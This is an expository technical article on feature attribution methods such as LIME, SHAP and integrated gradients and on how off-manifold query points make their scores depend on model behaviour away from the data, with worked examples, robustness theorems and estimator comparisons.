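# Robustness of feature attributions to off-manifold input perturbations

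## Feature attributions and the region where the data lie

A feature attribution gives each feature of an input a score for how much it contributed to one prediction of a machine-learning model. For example, if a model predicts salaries from age, education and other facts, an attribution might credit age with $4,000 of the gap between one person's predicted salary and the average prediction. Engineers use these scores to debug models, and an auditor may use them to check whether a lending model relies on an applicant's race.

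Most methods get the scores by running the model on altered copies of the input. For example, they hide or change the age and see how the prediction changes. Many of these copies are unlike anything in the training data, and the model's output on them depends on incidental details of its architecture and training. Ordinary accuracy tests don't check this output. The scores can then reflect behaviour that never matters for a real case, and anyone able to change that behaviour can change the scores. Research on robustness to off-manifold perturbations studies this weakness and ways to limit it. "Manifold" is the field's loose word for the region where real data lie.

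### The model, the data and three meanings of "manifold"

The model $f$ takes a vector $x=(x_1,\dots,x_d)$ of $d$ features and returns one number, which for a classifier is usually the probability of one class. The explained input, also written $x$, is the one whose prediction someone wants to understand, and its attribution is the vector $\phi(f,x)=(\phi_1,\dots,\phi_d)$. The data follow a distribution with density $p$. When the features take only discrete values, such as 0 and 1, $p(x)$ is the probability of $x$. The support of $p$ is roughly the set of inputs where $p$ is above zero.

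In geometry a manifold is a smooth surface, possibly curved, and in this field it usually has far fewer dimensions than the space around it. A picture of 100 by 100 grey pixels is a point in a space of 10,000 dimensions, but small realistic changes to a face, such as a turn of the head or a shift in the light, move that point in only a few directions. The tangent space at a point on the surface is the set of directions in which one can take a tiny step and stay on the surface. Work on gradients relies on this geometric sense of "manifold". Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, use "data manifold" for the whole support of the data distribution. Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, mean a high-density set, either $\mathcal{D}_\epsilon=\{x: p(x)>\epsilon\}$ for some threshold $\epsilon$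 or the smallest region that holds a stated share $\alpha$ of the probability.

The same input can lie inside the region in one of these senses and outside it in another. A bell curve has positive density everywhere, so every input lies in its support, but a high-density set excludes the tails. Data confined exactly to a surface have no ordinary density because the surface has zero volume, so any definition that multiplies by $p(x)$ must be modified. The threshold $\epsilon$ also depends on units, since recording height in centimetres instead of metres divides every density by 100. Fixing the share $\alpha$ avoids that problem. "Off-manifold" means outside whichever region the author has in mind, where the density is zero or very low.

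### Scores from removing features

*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) showed that 26 existing explanation methods work by simulating the removal of features. Few models accept inputs with missing features, so the method has to fill in replacement values. It then evaluates the model at these altered inputs, which are called its query points.

Occlusion is the simplest case. It replaces one feature with a reference value $b_i$, often zero, and records the drop:

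$$\phi_i = f(x) - f(x \text{ with } x_i \text{ set to } b_i).$$

For photographs, occlusion uses a patch that slides across the image as the feature. It makes one comparison per feature, always starting from the full input, so it can miss features that can substitute for each other. For example, if a model approves a loan when either of two documents is present, and both are present, hiding either one doesn't change the decision, so both score zero.

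LIME hides many features at once. As Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe it, the method first splits the input into parts that a person can recognise, such as the words of a text or the "super-pixels" of an image (connected patches of similar colour). It picks at random how many parts to keep and which ones, and writes the choice as a vector $z'$ of ones and zeros. It turns $z'$ back into a real input $z$ by deleting the missing words or greying out the missing patches, and runs the model on $z$. After a few thousand such samples it fits a simple model $g$, usually linear, by minimising

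$$\sum_{z,z'} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2 + \Omega(g), \qquad \pi_x(z)=\exp\!\bigl(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2\bigr).$$

The coefficients of $g$ are the attributions. The term $\Omega$ penalises complexity, in practice by capping the number of nonzero coefficients. The weight $\pi_x$ is larger for samples closer to $x$ under some distance $D$, and $\sigma$ sets how quickly it falls with distance. A sample can be close to $x$ without being realistic. For example, a photograph with one grey patch is close to the original and gets nearly full weight, whether or not such a picture could occur in the data.

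The third method comes from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley worked out how to divide a team's winnings among its members, and the same formula can divide a prediction among features. It needs a value function $v(S)$, a rule for what the model predicts when only the features in the set $S$ are known. The Shapley value of feature $i$ is then

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq [d]\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl(v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr),$$

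where $[d]$ is the set of all features. Imagine revealing the features one at a time in random order. The fraction is the probability that exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$, so $\phi_i$ is the average change in $v$ when feature $i$ arrives. The exact sum uses $v$ on all $2^d$ subsets, about a million for 20 features, and practical methods sample instead.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, which introduced the SHAP family of methods, found a link between the Shapley value and LIME. If one drops the penalty $\Omega$ and weights each choice of kept features by

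$$\frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|S|}\,|S|\,(d-|S|)},$$

"A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions" showed that LIME's regression returns the Shapley values exactly if the perturbed inputs are weighted in a particular way. The resulting method is called KernelSHAP. These weights don't keep the queries near $x$. With ten features, an input that keeps only one original feature gets the same weight as an input that keeps nine, and 70 times the weight of one that keeps five.

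### What stands in for a missing feature

The value function still needs a rule for filling the hole. Write $x_S$ for the known features and $\bar S$ for the missing ones. Three rules dominate:

- Baseline removal inserts fixed reference values $b$: $v(S)=f(x_S,b_{\bar S})$.
- Marginal removal averages over missing values drawn from the data without regard to the known ones: $v(S)=\mathbb{E}[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})]$.
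- Conditional removal averages over missing values that are plausible given the known ones: $v(S)=\mathbb{E}[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S]$.

Lin and colleagues write baseline, marginal and conditional removal as averages of the model's output over a distribution for the missing values, and the three differ only in that distribution. Marginal and conditional removal are the same when the features are independent. Occlusion and the image version of LIME use baseline removal. For tabular data, LIME draws each replacement independently, from values other than the original.

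Lundberg and Lee define SHAP's value function by conditional removal, then assume independent features to make the calculation feasible, which turns it into marginal removal. Also assuming a linear model reduces the average to a single query with the missing features at their means, which is baseline removal. Covert and colleagues report that the SHAP software uses marginal removal by default. On correlated data, this computes a different quantity from the one in SHAP's definition. True conditional removal requires an estimate of how the missing features depend on the known ones, and the available estimators also have errors.

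Many papers call marginal removal "interventional" because it treats the known values as if someone had set them by hand. Taufiq and colleagues point out that marginal removal matches an actual intervention only when the model's inputs do not causally influence one another. Papers on robustness call baseline and marginal removal "off-manifold" value functions and conditional removal "on-manifold".

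The Shapley value is appealing partly because it is the only way of dividing $v$ that satisfies four properties. Efficiency requires the scores to add up to $v([d])-v(\emptyset)$. Symmetry gives equal scores to two features that always change $v$ by the same amount, and the dummy property gives zero to a feature that never changes $v$. Linearity requires that if $v$ is a weighted sum of two value functions, its scores are the same weighted sum of those functions' scores.

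These are statements about $v$, but users usually want statements about $f$. Efficiency is easy to restate in terms of $f$. Under all three rules $v([d])=f(x)$, so the scores sum to the difference between $f(x)$ and a starting value, which is $f(b)$ for baseline removal and the average prediction $\mathbb{E}[f(X)]$ for the other two.

Under the dummy property for models, a feature that the model $f$ ignores should score zero. Baseline and marginal removal guarantee this. Conditional removal does not, because an ignored feature may carry information about a feature that the model uses, in which case knowing the ignored feature changes $v$.

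For a linear model with weights $w_i$, marginal removal gives $\phi_i=w_i(x_i-\mathbb{E}[X_i])$, so two features with equal weights and equal values get different scores if their averages differ. Symmetry for models, as defined in *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (Yeh, Lee and colleagues, 2022), therefore requires the model, the data distribution and the baseline all to be symmetric in the two features.

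### Scores from gradients

When $f$ is differentiable there is a cheaper route. The gradient attribution is the slope of the model at the explained input,

$$\phi_i=\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x),$$

and some versions take its absolute value. Computing it takes one backward pass through a neural network. It has a well-known blind spot, which Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, illustrate with the one-feature model $f(x)=1-e^{-5x}$. Between $x=0$ and $x=1$ the output climbs from 0 to about 0.993, yet the slope at $x=1$ is only 0.034. The curve has flattened out by then, and the gradient rates the feature as almost irrelevant.

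Integrated gradients repairs this by adding up slopes along the straight line from a baseline $b$ to $x$:

$$\phi_i=(x_i-b_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\bigl(b+\alpha(x-b)\bigr)\,d\alpha.$$

By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the scores sum to $f(x)-f(b)$, the same total as under baseline removal. In the example above, the single feature receives the full 0.993. Software approximates the integral with 20 to 300 steps, each of which queries the model at a point away from $x$.

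The plain gradient does not query the model far from the input, but it can still depend on how the model behaves away from the data. Each component measures the response to changing one coordinate while the others stay fixed. If the data lie on a thin surface, that change usually moves the input off it.

### How altered inputs leave the data

A bank's credit model might score a 22-year-old applicant who has been in her job for one year. To hide her time in the job, marginal removal replaces it with values drawn from other customers, one of whom may be a 58-year-old man with thirty years at the same firm. The model then scores a 22-year-old with thirty years of service, which is impossible even though each value is ordinary by itself. How often this happens depends on how the hidden feature is correlated with the known ones. If it is independent of them, the mixed record is as realistic as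 a real one.

Almost every alteration to an image is visible. Greying out a dog's head produces a picture of a dog with a grey patch, not a picture of the same scene without the head. Yeh and colleagues imagine a classifier that happens to answer "dog" for any image full of random black pixels. Its attribution for a real photograph of a dog would then depend a good deal on how it handles black pixels. Blurring looks gentler, but Covert and colleagues note that it does not remove large smooth objects such as mountains.

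Deleting words from a text can produce an off-manifold input, but does not always do so. Deleting "film" and "was" from "The film was not good" leaves "The not good", which no reviewer would write. Deleting only "not" leaves "The film was good", a normal sentence with the opposite meaning.

For integrated gradients, the problem arises along the path from the baseline to the input. The path from a black image to a photograph consists of dimmed copies of the photograph. Sarpong and Commey warn that when the baseline is zero, the early part of the path can fall outside the support of the data, where no training data constrain the model's gradients. Deletion tests, which judge an attribution by removing the top-scoring features and measuring how much the prediction falls, also create inputs that can lie outside the support.

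### Three different changes

Papers on robustness use "perturbation" for three different changes, sometimes in identical phrases. When Sarpong and Commey list "off-manifold perturbations" among the failures of attribution methods, they mean the inputs that the explainer itself creates to query the model each time it runs. No attacker is involved, and neither the model nor the input being explained changes.

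Yeh and colleagues also write of robustness to "off-manifold perturbations", and they mean a change to the model. They compare two models $f_1$ and $f_2$, with value functions $v_1$ and $v_2$, and call a value function strong T-robust if

$$\max_x |f_1(x)-f_2(x)|\,p(x)\le\epsilon \quad\text{implies}\quad |v_1(S)-v_2(S)|\le T\epsilon \text{ for every } S.$$

The factor $p(x)$ allows large differences where data are scarce. With $\epsilon=0.01$, the models may differ by up to 1 at a point of density 0.01 and by up to 100 at a point of density 0.0001. Taufiq and colleagues' variant, subspace T-robustness, drops the weighting and limits the difference only on a chosen region. Both definitions address a practical threat that Slack and colleagues demonstrated. They built classifiers that base decisions on race for real records but switch to harmless features on inputs that look like query points,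 which hid the role of race in the Shapley scores.

The remaining change moves the explained input from $x$ to a nearby $x'$ and leaves the model unchanged. Ghorbani and colleagues altered images very slightly, kept the predictions the same, and got substantially different attributions. Most work on "attribution robustness" concerns this kind of change. The survey by Sarpong and Commey lists two robustness axioms, both of which compare two inputs under a single model. The first requires the attribution to be continuous in the input. The second is stricter and requires a constant $L$ such that $\|\phi(x)-\phi(x')\|\le L\|x-x'\|$ for all pairs of inputs.

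The density-weighted definition, by contrast, bounds the effect of changing the model but does not bound the effect of moving the input. A removal rule can satisfy one guarantee without the other. Lin and colleagues prove that under baseline removal $v(S)$ changes no faster with the input than the model does, but Yeh and colleagues prove that baseline removal fails strong T-robustness for every finite $T$.

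The other two changes, to the model and to the explained input, also involve the query points. A removal-based explainer evaluates the model only at $x$ and at its query points, so changing the model can change the scores only by changing its outputs at those points. Moving the explained input also moves the query points.

### Two features that nearly always agree

To compare the definitions, suppose a lender's file has two columns from different sources, both meant to record whether an applicant owns a home. The columns nearly always agree. One model uses only the first column, $f=x_1$, and another uses only the second, $g=x_2$.

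| Input $(x_1,x_2)$ | Probability $p$ | $f=x_1$ | $g=x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0.49 | 0 | 0 |
| (1,1) | 0.49 | 1 | 1 |
| (1,0) | 0.01 | 1 | 0 |
| (0,1) | 0.01 | 0 | 1 |

The explained input is $(1,1)$, where both models return 1. Each model's average prediction is 0.5, so under marginal or conditional removal every attribution divides the same total of 0.5 between the two columns. The models agree on 98% of the data, so accuracy on typical cases is little help in determining which model a lender has or how the credit should be divided. Their predictions differ by at most 1, or by at most 0.01 after weighting by $p$.

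All four inputs belong to the support. A high-density set with threshold 0.05 contains only $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$, and the diagonal line $x_1=x_2$ plays the part of the thin surface. For two features the Shapley formula shrinks to an average over two orders:

$$\phi_1=\tfrac12\bigl[v(\{1\})-v(\emptyset)\bigr]+\tfrac12\bigl[v(\{1,2\})-v(\{2\})\bigr],$$

and likewise for $\phi_2$.

To find $v(\{1\})$, an explainer keeps $x_1=1$ and fills in $x_2$. Baseline removal with reference $(0,0)$ always queries $(1,0)$. Marginal removal draws $x_2$ independently of $x_1$ and gets 0 half the time, so half its queries are also $(1,0)$, which makes up 1% of the data. Conditional removal draws $x_2$ given $x_1=1$, so it gets 0 with probability $0.01/0.50$, or 2%.

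## Why predictions on the data do not fix an attribution

The two home-ownership models agree on 98% of applicants, yet their Shapley scores are opposites. Take $f=x_1$ under marginal removal, with $(1,1)$ as the explained input. The average prediction is 0.5, so $v(\emptyset)=0.5$. Fixing the first column at 1 makes $f$ return 1 whatever stands in the second, so $v(\{1\})=1$. Fixing only the second column has no effect on $f$, so $v(\{2\})$ stays at 0.5. With both columns known, $v(\{1,2\})=1$, and the scores are

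$$\phi_1=\tfrac12(1-0.5)+\tfrac12(1-0.5)=0.5,\qquad \phi_2=\tfrac12(0.5-0.5)+\tfrac12(1-1)=0.$$

The same steps for $g=x_2$ give $(0,0.5)$. Baseline removal with reference $(0,0)$ gives $(1,0)$ for $f$ and $(0,1)$ for $g$. These attributions sum to 1 instead of 0.5 because baseline removal starts from a prediction of 0 instead of the average prediction.

Both answers describe their models correctly, since $f$ does ignore the second column and $g$ does ignore the first.

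### What the data leave open

To see how much freedom the data leave, suppose the columns always agree, so that $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$ each have probability 0.5 and mixed records never occur. Take any model that returns 0 at $(0,0)$ and 1 at $(1,1)$, and write $s$ for its output at $(1,0)$ and $t$ for its output at $(0,1)$. Under marginal removal, $v(\{1\})=(1+s)/2$ and $v(\{2\})=(1+t)/2$, which gives

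$$\phi_1=\tfrac14+\tfrac{s-t}{4},\qquad \phi_2=\tfrac14-\tfrac{s-t}{4}.$$

The data fix the total at 0.5, but the split depends only on $s$ and $t$, the model's outputs for combinations of values that no applicant has. For $f$ they are 1 and 0, and for $g$ they are 0 and 1. A model that requires both columns to be 1 has $s=t=0$ and splits the credit evenly, as does a model that requires at least one of them to be 1. If the outputs are probabilities, $\phi_1$ can be anything from 0 to 0.5. Without that restriction, it has no limit. For example, $s=100$ and $t=0$ give scores of 25.25 and −24.75 for a prediction that is only 0.5 above average.

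Continuous data allow the same thing, as Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Mutual information-based group explainers with coalition structure for machine learning model explanations*, show with three features of mean zero. The features $x_1$ and $x_2$ both equal a shared hidden quantity plus a little independent noise, while $x_3$ is independent of them. The models

$$f_\alpha(x)=(1+\alpha)x_1+(1-\alpha)x_2+x_3,\qquad 0\le\alpha\le1,$$

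make almost the same predictions for every $\alpha$. Their marginal Shapley scores are $(1+\alpha)x_1$, $(1-\alpha)x_2$ and $x_3$. Moving $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 therefore doubles the first score and wipes out the second, and shrinking the noise doesn't help.

A second, more extreme example from the same paper uses the model $(x_1-x_2)/\sqrt{\delta}$, where $\delta$ is the standard deviation of the noise. At $\delta=0.01$, its predictions typically have a magnitude of about 0.14, but the two attribution scores typically have magnitudes around 10 and nearly cancel. Gradients are similarly undetermined, because data on a thin surface do not fix a model's slope in directions that leave the surface.

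Ordinary retraining can also change which features get credit, without any contrived model. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) found unstable feature rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. They regard that figure as a lower bound because their survey had little power to detect milder instability. They also give a computer-checked proof that no ranking of strongly related features can be at once faithful to each model, stable under retraining and complete (ordering every pair). If two equally good models rank a pair in opposite orders, a faithful ranking must reverse that pair when one model replaces the other.

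The 68% does not measure off-manifold effects alone, because the rankings concern a feature's importance over a whole dataset and retrained models can also differ on real data. The proposed remedy, averaging the scores of at least 25 retrained models, brings flips below 1% and leaves interchangeable features tied, but the averaged scores no longer describe the one model that a lender has deployed. People have also deliberately changed how models behave away from the data so that the models show misleading attributions.

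### Three properties that cannot all hold

A method that disregarded the mixed records altogether would satisfy what Lin and colleagues call strong implementation invariance, which requires equal attributions for any two models that agree on the support of the data. Weak implementation invariance requires equal attributions only for models that agree on every possible input.

Suppose a method satisfies strong implementation invariance, efficiency and the dummy property for models. We apply it to $f$ and $g$ at $x=(1,1)$ when the columns always agree.

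1. The models agree on the support, so $\phi(f,x)=\phi(g,x)$.
2. Since $f$ ignores the second column, $\phi_2(f,x)=0$. Since $g$ ignores the first, $\phi_1(g,x)=0$.
3. Steps 1 and 2 together give $\phi_1(f,x)=\phi_1(g,x)=0$, so both scores of $f$ are zero.
4. Efficiency requires the scores of $f$ to add up to $f(1,1)-\mathbb{E}[f(X)]=0.5$, which is a contradiction.

With the baseline $(0,0)$, the required total is 1 and the same contradiction follows. The argument doesn't depend on the Shapley formula, so averaging over subsets differently won't avoid the contradiction.

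The same problem arises when the columns sometimes disagree. In the original table, they disagree 2% of the time and all four inputs belong to the support, so strong implementation invariance does not require $f$ and $g$ to have the same scores. But the dummy property and efficiency still force the scores $(0.5,0)$ for $f$ and $(0,0.5)$ for $g$. Any method with those two properties must move 0.5 of credit from one column to the other when $g$ replaces $f$, however rare the mixed records are.

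Existing methods differ in which property they lack:

| Method | Dummy property | Efficiency | Strong implementation invariance | Scores of $f$ when the columns always agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline Shapley, integrated gradients | yes | yes | no | (1, 0) |
| Marginal Shapley | yes | yes | no | (0.5, 0) |
| Conditional Shapley | no | yes | yes | (0.25, 0.25) |
| Occlusion with conditional removal | yes | no | yes | (0, 0) |

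The last row compares $f(x)$ with the average prediction given all the other features. If the model ignores a feature, that average equals $f(x)$ and the feature scores zero. Here each column determines the other, so the average also equals $f(x)$ when either one is hidden. Both columns therefore score zero, and neither is credited with any of the 0.5.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use this same pair of columns to argue against conditional removal, which gives the second column 0.25 although $f$ never uses it. They consider this plainly wrong. Their case for marginal removal distinguishes an applicant's real attributes from the program's inputs. The real attributes may influence one another, but changing one input leaves the others unchanged, and marginal removal computes the average effect of such a change. This answers the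 objection that real features influence one another, provided the question is about the program and not the applicant.

In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) worry about the same failure in fairness audits, where a nonzero score for a protected attribute could wrongly convince an auditor that the model uses it. They trained a linear model to predict diabetes progression. The model used only three of the ten features, but conditional removal gave nonzero scores to the other seven. Their estimator may account for part of this, because it averages over training records that share the patient's exact values, and such records are scarce when features are continuous.

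A lender could move all of a model's weight from a protected column to a near-copy of it. Marginal removal would then correctly show that the model ignores the protected column, even though the model would treat applicants almost exactly as before. An auditor who cares about how applicants are treated has reason to prefer a score that stays nearly the same after the swap. The dummy property rules out such a score because it requires zero for any column the model ignores.

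Researchers call the two aims "true to the model" and "true to the data". An explainer that has only the data and the model's predictions on them cannot compute $s$ or $t$, so it can only aim to be true to the data. *ExplainerPFN* (2026), which estimates feature importance without any access to the model, is in this position. Someone who can query the model can choose either aim. For a linear model, the marginal answer is quite informative because the same weights govern the model's behaviour everywhere. For a large neural network, the outputs at mixed records may be accidents of training, and a score that depends on them would accurately reflect those accidents.

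The contradiction arises only when features can stand in for each other. *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) gives conditions that rule this out. The outcome must be an exact and sufficiently smooth function of the features, and no feature may be fully determined by the others. Each feature must also vary continuously over its possible range once the others are known. Under these conditions, a model's predictions on the data do not depend on a feature exactly when that feature adds no information about the outcome beyond what the others provide. So if one model does not depend on a feature on the data, neither does any model that makes the same predictions there.

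Marginal scores can still be misleading on such data. Miroshnikov and colleagues consider two features whose values always lie within a band around a curve, with some free variation inside it. They define a function that equals 1 on a rectangle outside the band and 0 everywhere else. The function is 0 for every real record, but its marginal scores are not 0. Adding it to any model changes that model's marginal scores without changing its predictions on the data.

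### How much depends on where the queries fall

The damage should be small if most query points land where the two models agree. Lin and colleagues turn this into a bound. Choose a region $R$ and let $\Delta$ be the largest difference between the models inside it. Let $Q_S$ be the share of query points that fall in $R$ when the explainer keeps the features in $S$, and suppose both models' outputs lie between $-B$ and $B$. Then

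$$|v_f(S)-v_g(S)|\le \Delta\,Q_S+2B\,(1-Q_S).$$

The proof splits an average over query points into the points inside $R$ and the points outside it. Each point inside $R$ contributes a difference of at most $\Delta$, and the only bound for points outside is $2B$, because both outputs lie between $-B$ and $B$.

For the home-ownership models, let $R$ contain the two common inputs $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$, so $\Delta=0$, and take $B=1$. Marginal removal with $S=\{1\}$ queries $(1,1)$ and $(1,0)$ equally often, so $Q_S=0.5$ and the bound is 1. The actual gap is 0.5, because $v_f(\{1\})=1$ and $v_g(\{1\})=0.5$. The bound is loose because $B=1$ allows outputs down to −1, which these models never produce. Subtracting 0.5 from both models leaves every difference unchanged and reduces $B$ to 0.5, which makes the bound exact. The table uses that smaller $B$ and the original probabilities.

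| Removal rule | $Q_S$ for $S=\{1\}$ | Bound | Actual gap in $v(\{1\})$ | Scores of $f$ | Scores of $g$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline (0,0) | 0 | 1 | 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Marginal | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | (0.5, 0) | (0, 0.5) |
| Conditional | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.02 | (0.26, 0.24) | (0.24, 0.26) |

Better agreement on the data lowers $\Delta$ but does not change the term $2B(1-Q_S)$. When $Q_S$ is near zero, as it may be for photographs full of grey patches, the bound is close to the trivial $2B$, and testing on real data gives no guarantee about the value function. Enlarging the region $R$ does not solve the problem either. If $R$ contains all four inputs, every query falls inside it, but $\Delta$ rises to 1.

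In the conditional row, each score moves by only 0.02, yet the top-ranked column changes, so stable scores do not guarantee a stable ranking. This fits the finding of Caraker and colleagues that switching to conditional scores does not give a reliable ranking of features with equal causal effects.

### From value functions to scores

If no value of $v$ changes by more than $D$, each difference $v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)$ changes by at most $2D$, and so does the Shapley score that averages them. Combining $d$ such changes into one distance gives the model-change theorem of Lin and colleagues:

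$$\|\phi(f,x)-\phi(g,x)\|_2\le 2\sqrt d\;D.$$

For baseline and marginal removal, $D$ is the largest difference between the models over all possible inputs. For conditional removal, it is the largest difference over the support only. The bound for occlusion is the same as for the Shapley value, with a factor of $2\sqrt d$. The factor is $\sqrt d$ for RISE, which scores a feature by the average prediction over random subsets that keep it. If two models with ten features never differ by more than 0.01, their Shapley vectors are at most about 0.063 apart.

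Setting $D=0$ recovers the two kinds of implementation invariance. Every removal-based method satisfies the weak kind, since it uses nothing but the model's outputs. Lin and colleagues note that some other attribution methods fail even that. The theorem guarantees the strong kind only for conditional removal. (Their companion theorem about moving the explained input favours baseline and marginal removal instead.)

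The researchers checked the theorem on four normally distributed features, the first two of them identical. One logistic regression had coefficients 5, 0, 3 and 1, and the other had 0, 5, 3 and 1, so the two models made the same prediction on every possible record. Their Shapley scores were nearly the same with conditional removal, but could differ greatly with baseline or marginal removal. The advantage of conditional removal shrank when the researchers lowered the correlation between the first two features, as expected from the region-share bound. Occlusion and LIME behaved similarly.

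The theorem guarantees less in practice than this experiment might suggest. It assumes exact conditional distributions, whereas a real estimator can place query points outside the support. Its bound also depends on the largest disagreement anywhere in the support, however rare. In the original home-ownership table, $D=1$ under every removal rule, so the bound is always 2.83. The actual distances are 1.41 for baseline, 0.71 for marginal and 0.03 for conditional removal. The region-share bound is tighter here because it accounts for how rarely conditional removal queries a mixed record.

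Lin and colleagues suggest that attributions should survive small changes to a model, such as accurate compression. For baseline and marginal removal, this requires the compressed model to match the original at the query points as well as on the data. If engineers have compared the two models only on test data, their attributions could still be quite different.

Miroshnikov and colleagues prove a bound that is closer to what ordinary testing measures. For conditional Shapley values, the root-mean-square change in the scores over the data is at most the root-mean-square difference between the two models' predictions on the same data. For $f$ and $g$, this bound is $\sqrt{0.02}$, or about 0.14, and the actual change is about 0.10. Because the bound applies to an average, the scores can still change a lot for unusual people. For example, an applicant with the mixed record $(1,0)$ gets conditional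 scores of $(0.74,-0.24)$ from $f$ and $(0.24,-0.74)$ from $g$. These scores should differ, since $f$ predicts 1 and $g$ predicts 0.

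## Filling in missing features with realistic values

Conditional removal avoids most impossible records by filling each gap with values that fit the known ones. For the two home-ownership columns, the table of probabilities contains everything the calculation needs. Take $f=x_1$ at $(1,1)$. With nothing known, the average prediction is 0.5. Knowing that $x_1=1$ settles the prediction, so $v(\{1\})=1$. Knowing only that $x_2=1$ leaves a 98% chance that the first column also holds a 1, so $v(\{2\})=0.98$. The scores are

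$$\phi_1=\tfrac12(1-0.5)+\tfrac12(1-0.98)=0.26,\qquad \phi_2=\tfrac12(0.98-0.5)+\tfrac12(1-1)=0.24.$$

The same steps give $(0.24,0.26)$ for $g=x_2$, so swapping the models barely changes the scores. The drawback is that the second column gets almost half of the credit for a prediction by $f$, which does not use that column. Researchers disagree about whether this is a mistake, since the answer depends on what an attribution is for.

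Conditional distributions are also hard to estimate in practice, because a lender has only its records of past applicants to work from. With ten features, 1,022 subsets leave some features known and others missing. Each subset needs its own conditional distribution, and the known values change from one applicant to the next.

### Averaging over matching records

The most direct estimate averages the model's predictions over the training records that match the explained input on the known features. Sundararajan and Najmi describe a procedure that starts with the average prediction over all training records, then goes through the features in some order. At each feature, it deletes the records that disagree with the explained input, averages the predictions on the remaining records, and credits the change to that feature. It repeats this for every order and averages the credits. The procedure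 queries the model only on real records, so the model's behaviour on unrealistic inputs can't affect the result.

This works well for the ownership columns. In a file of 1,000 applicants, about 500 have $x_2=1$, and $f$ returns 1 for about 490 of them. It fails for continuous features, because an income of $41,237.16 probably matches nobody else's. If every value in the explained record is unique, matching on the first feature in any order excludes all the other records, so that feature is credited with all of $f(x)-\mathbb{E}[f(X)]$. Averaging over orders then gives every feature the same score, regardless of the model. Sundararajan and Najmi report that adding a tiny amount of noise has this effect on their diabetes data, where body mass index and sex get identical scores. They also tried counting values as matches when they were within 0.1 or 0.2 standard deviations of each other, but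 the scores changed with the width, and they found no clear way to choose it.

When an input has one unusual value, filling in features from matching records can give credit to a feature the model ignores. Yeh and colleagues use the model $f(x)=10x_1-10x_2$ with three independent features, each following a standard normal distribution, and explain the input $(3,-3,10)$. The prediction is 60 and the average is 0, so the correct conditional scores are $(30,30,0)$. No other record has a third value near 10, so an average over close matches contains little besides the explained record itself, and knowing $x_3$ alone appears to raise the prediction from 0 to 60. Exact matching therefore gives $x_3$ as much credit as each of the other two features. Replacing each record with a narrow normal distribution and sampling from those distributions solves the problem, but it took more than 10,000 records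 for this three-feature model.

### Assuming a shape for the data

Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, proposed several estimators that need less data because they assume more. The simplest treats the features as jointly Gaussian (a bell curve in many dimensions) with mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$. The missing features, given the known ones, are then also Gaussian, with mean and covariance

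$$\mu_{\bar S}+A\,(x_S-\mu_S)\qquad\text{and}\qquad \Sigma_{\bar S\bar S}-A\,\Sigma_{S\bar S},\qquad\text{where}\quad A=\Sigma_{\bar S S}\Sigma_{SS}^{-1}.$$

The explainer estimates the features' mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ from the training data and uses them to compute the distribution of the missing values given the known ones. The mean of this conditional distribution shifts according to how far the known values are from their averages, and its covariance gives the remaining uncertainty. The explainer then draws missing values from this distribution and averages the model's outputs.

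For a linear model, only the conditional mean of the missing features matters, so the effect of correlation on the attributions is easy to calculate. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) studies $f(x)=x_1+2x_2+3x_3$ at $(1,1,1)$, where each feature has mean 0 and variance 1. If the features are independent, their attributions are $(1,2,3)$. If $x_2$ and $x_3$ have correlation $\rho$, learning that $x_2=1$ raises the expected value of $x_3$ from 0 to $\rho$, so $v(\{2\})=2+3\rho$, and likewise $v(\{3\})=3+2\rho$. The attributions become $(1,\;2+\rho/2,\;3-\rho/2)$. At $\rho=1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ each receive 2.5, although the coefficient of $x_3$ is 50% larger.

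Many real features, such as income with its long upper tail, don't follow a bell curve. A Gaussian copula handles this by modeling each feature's distribution separately from the dependence between features. It converts each value to its rank and then to the corresponding point on a bell curve, applies the Gaussian formulas there, and converts the sampled values back to the original scale.

If the dependence itself is far from Gaussian, Aas and colleagues go back to the records but weight them by similarity. For each training record $x^i$ they compute a distance that uses only the known features,

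$$D_S(x,x^i)=\sqrt{\frac{(x_S-x^i_S)^\top\Sigma_{SS}^{-1}(x_S-x^i_S)}{|S|}},\qquad w_i=\exp\!\left(-\frac{D_S(x,x^i)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

and average the model's outputs with weights $w_i$. A small $\sigma$ relies on a few close records and gives a noisy answer. A large $\sigma$ brings in dissimilar records, and as $\sigma$ grows without limit the method turns into marginal removal. Its queries also differ from those of exact matching. The explainer keeps the explained input's own known values and borrows only the missing ones, so it still splices two people together, even if they are similar people. Some dependence on off-manifold behaviour can get back in this way.

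Similar records become scarce as the number of known features grows, so the researchers also tested a combined method that uses weighted records when up to three features are known and a Gaussian or copula model when more are known. They tested the methods on simulated data, for which they could calculate the true conditional Shapley values. In the hardest test, a boosted-tree model made predictions from ten skewed, heavy-tailed features.

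| Estimator | Mean absolute error in the scores |
|---|---|
| KernelSHAP with marginal removal | 1.182 |
| TreeSHAP | 1.181 |
| Gaussian copula | 0.526 |
| Gaussian | 0.377 |
| Weighted records | 0.307 |
| Weighted records and copula | 0.236 |
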